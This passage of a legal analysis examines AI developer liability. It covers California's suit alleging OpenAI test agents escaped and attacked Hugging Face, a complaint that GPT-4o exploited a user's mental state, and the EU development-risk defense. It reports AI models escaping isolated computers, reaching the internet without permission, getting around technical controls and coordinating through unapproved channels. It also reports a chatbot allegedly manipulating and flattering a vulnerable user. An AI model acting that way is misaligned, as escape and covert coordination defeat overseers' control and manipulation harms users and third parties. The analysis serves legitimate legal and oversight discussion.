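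OpenAI's rival Anthropic published a report earlier in 2026 that fits the July attack better. Metz recalls in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* that an Anthropic researcher had asked an early version of the company's Mythos model to escape from an isolated computer and send a message. The model did so and then gained broad access to the internet without being asked. In a negligence case, the report could help prove what a reasonable developer should have anticipated, even if nobody at OpenAI had written anything similar.

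The strongest evidence may come from OpenAI's own technical report of August 2026, which goes beyond what AI might be able to do and describes what the company's agents were actually doing before the attack. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, staff investigated a security alert, traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test could continue. After a more serious compromise in early July, OpenAI added protections and resumed the tests on July 7, a day before the events leading to the attack began.

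OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication at the time. This bears on whether those leaders foresaw the attack, but it is weaker as a legal defense because American courts generally treat what employees learn in their work as known to the company. The report is OpenAI's reconstruction, though, and someone who writes with the attack in mind will naturally pick out the earlier alerts that point to it. To judge how clear the signs were, a court would also need to know how many similar alerts staff received that were not followed by an incident.

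The two sides also disagree about how the attack was discovered. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it. In its technical report, OpenAI says it detected suspicious activity itself on July 19 and informed Hugging Face the next day. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed a break-in on July 16.

For the deception claim, OpenAI's assurances matter more than its warnings. California alleges that the company promised strict control and constant oversight of its tests but broke its own policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report, names one of these policies, the Preparedness Framework, which called for continuous monitoring. If California can prove this, OpenAI's statements were misleading whether or not anyone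 could have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the suit seems to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about whom California chose to sue. But the statement could weaken OpenAI's defense on foreseeability, though only if the labs had identified the problem before July, because a reasonable lab would then have anticipated it.

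After the attack, OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and wrote that capable agents can now get around technical controls and work together through unapproved channels, according to the Los Angeles Times. In a lawsuit over a later escape, the statement would be a dated warning of the same behavior, but it can't prove what the company knew before the attack.

### A suit over harm to a ChatGPT user

Michael Lines used ChatGPT while it ran on GPT-4o. In *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), his lawyers allege that the model exploited intimate information about his deteriorating mental state to keep him hooked, and that OpenAI knew the product was dangerous. They cite a warning from the company's top safety researchers that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". They also allege that chief executive Sam Altman overruled his safety team and that OpenAI squeezed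 months of safety testing into one week to keep up with competitors.

The dates weaken part of this argument. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's alignment research and had just resigned, posted the sentence about "shiny products" on May 17, 2024, four days after GPT-4o's launch. OpenAI therefore couldn't have ignored his post when it launched the model, though the post predates the later updates. The post also describes the company's priorities without naming any harm to users. The August 2024 system card, which discusses emotional reliance, is closer to what Lines alleges.

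The lawyers also quote OpenAI's admission, made after the flattery episode of April 2025, that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". This may count as prior knowledge, depending on when the harm to Lines occurred. If the lawyers can prove their claim about rushed testing, it would show a lack of care rather than foresight. In response to suits by eight states over similar harms, OpenAI said that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve the model, according to the Associated Press.

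### Defects that nobody could have discovered

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless, which negligence law would require. A company can therefore be liable for a harm it had no reason to foresee.

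An exception, often called the state-of-the-art or development-risk defense, frees the manufacturer from liability if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not make it possible to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whether or not the company had it, so a developer can't rely on its own ignorance or its competitors'.

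A dated prediction is only partial evidence against this defense. Cotra's 2022 warning shows that someone had thought of models going around official channels, but not that a developer could have found this fault in a particular model. A published test that reveals the fault would be much stronger evidence. OpenAI had named flattery as a behavior and had been able to build a test for it, so under the new rules the defense would probably fail if a similar update harmed someone.

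Evidence that experts were surprised by a behavior, or had given it a low probability, doesn't establish the defense either, because the manufacturer would have to show that no available method could have revealed the defect. The researchers in the emergent misalignment survey found the real results highly surprising, yet Betley's group had discovered the effect with ordinary fine-tuning and a few questions.

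Under the directive, the relevant period can also extend past the product's release if the manufacturer keeps control of the product, for example by supplying updates. Research published after launch can therefore defeat the defense for a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers. Member states may exclude the defense for certain kinds of products under some conditions, and Finland and Luxembourg excluded it entirely under the previous directive.

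The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, while earlier products remain under the 1985 directive. Only individuals can claim compensation, and the harms covered include medically recognized psychological damage. A case like Lines's could fall under the rules if it concerned a newer model and a user in the EU, but a company in Hugging Face's position could not use them to recover its own losses.
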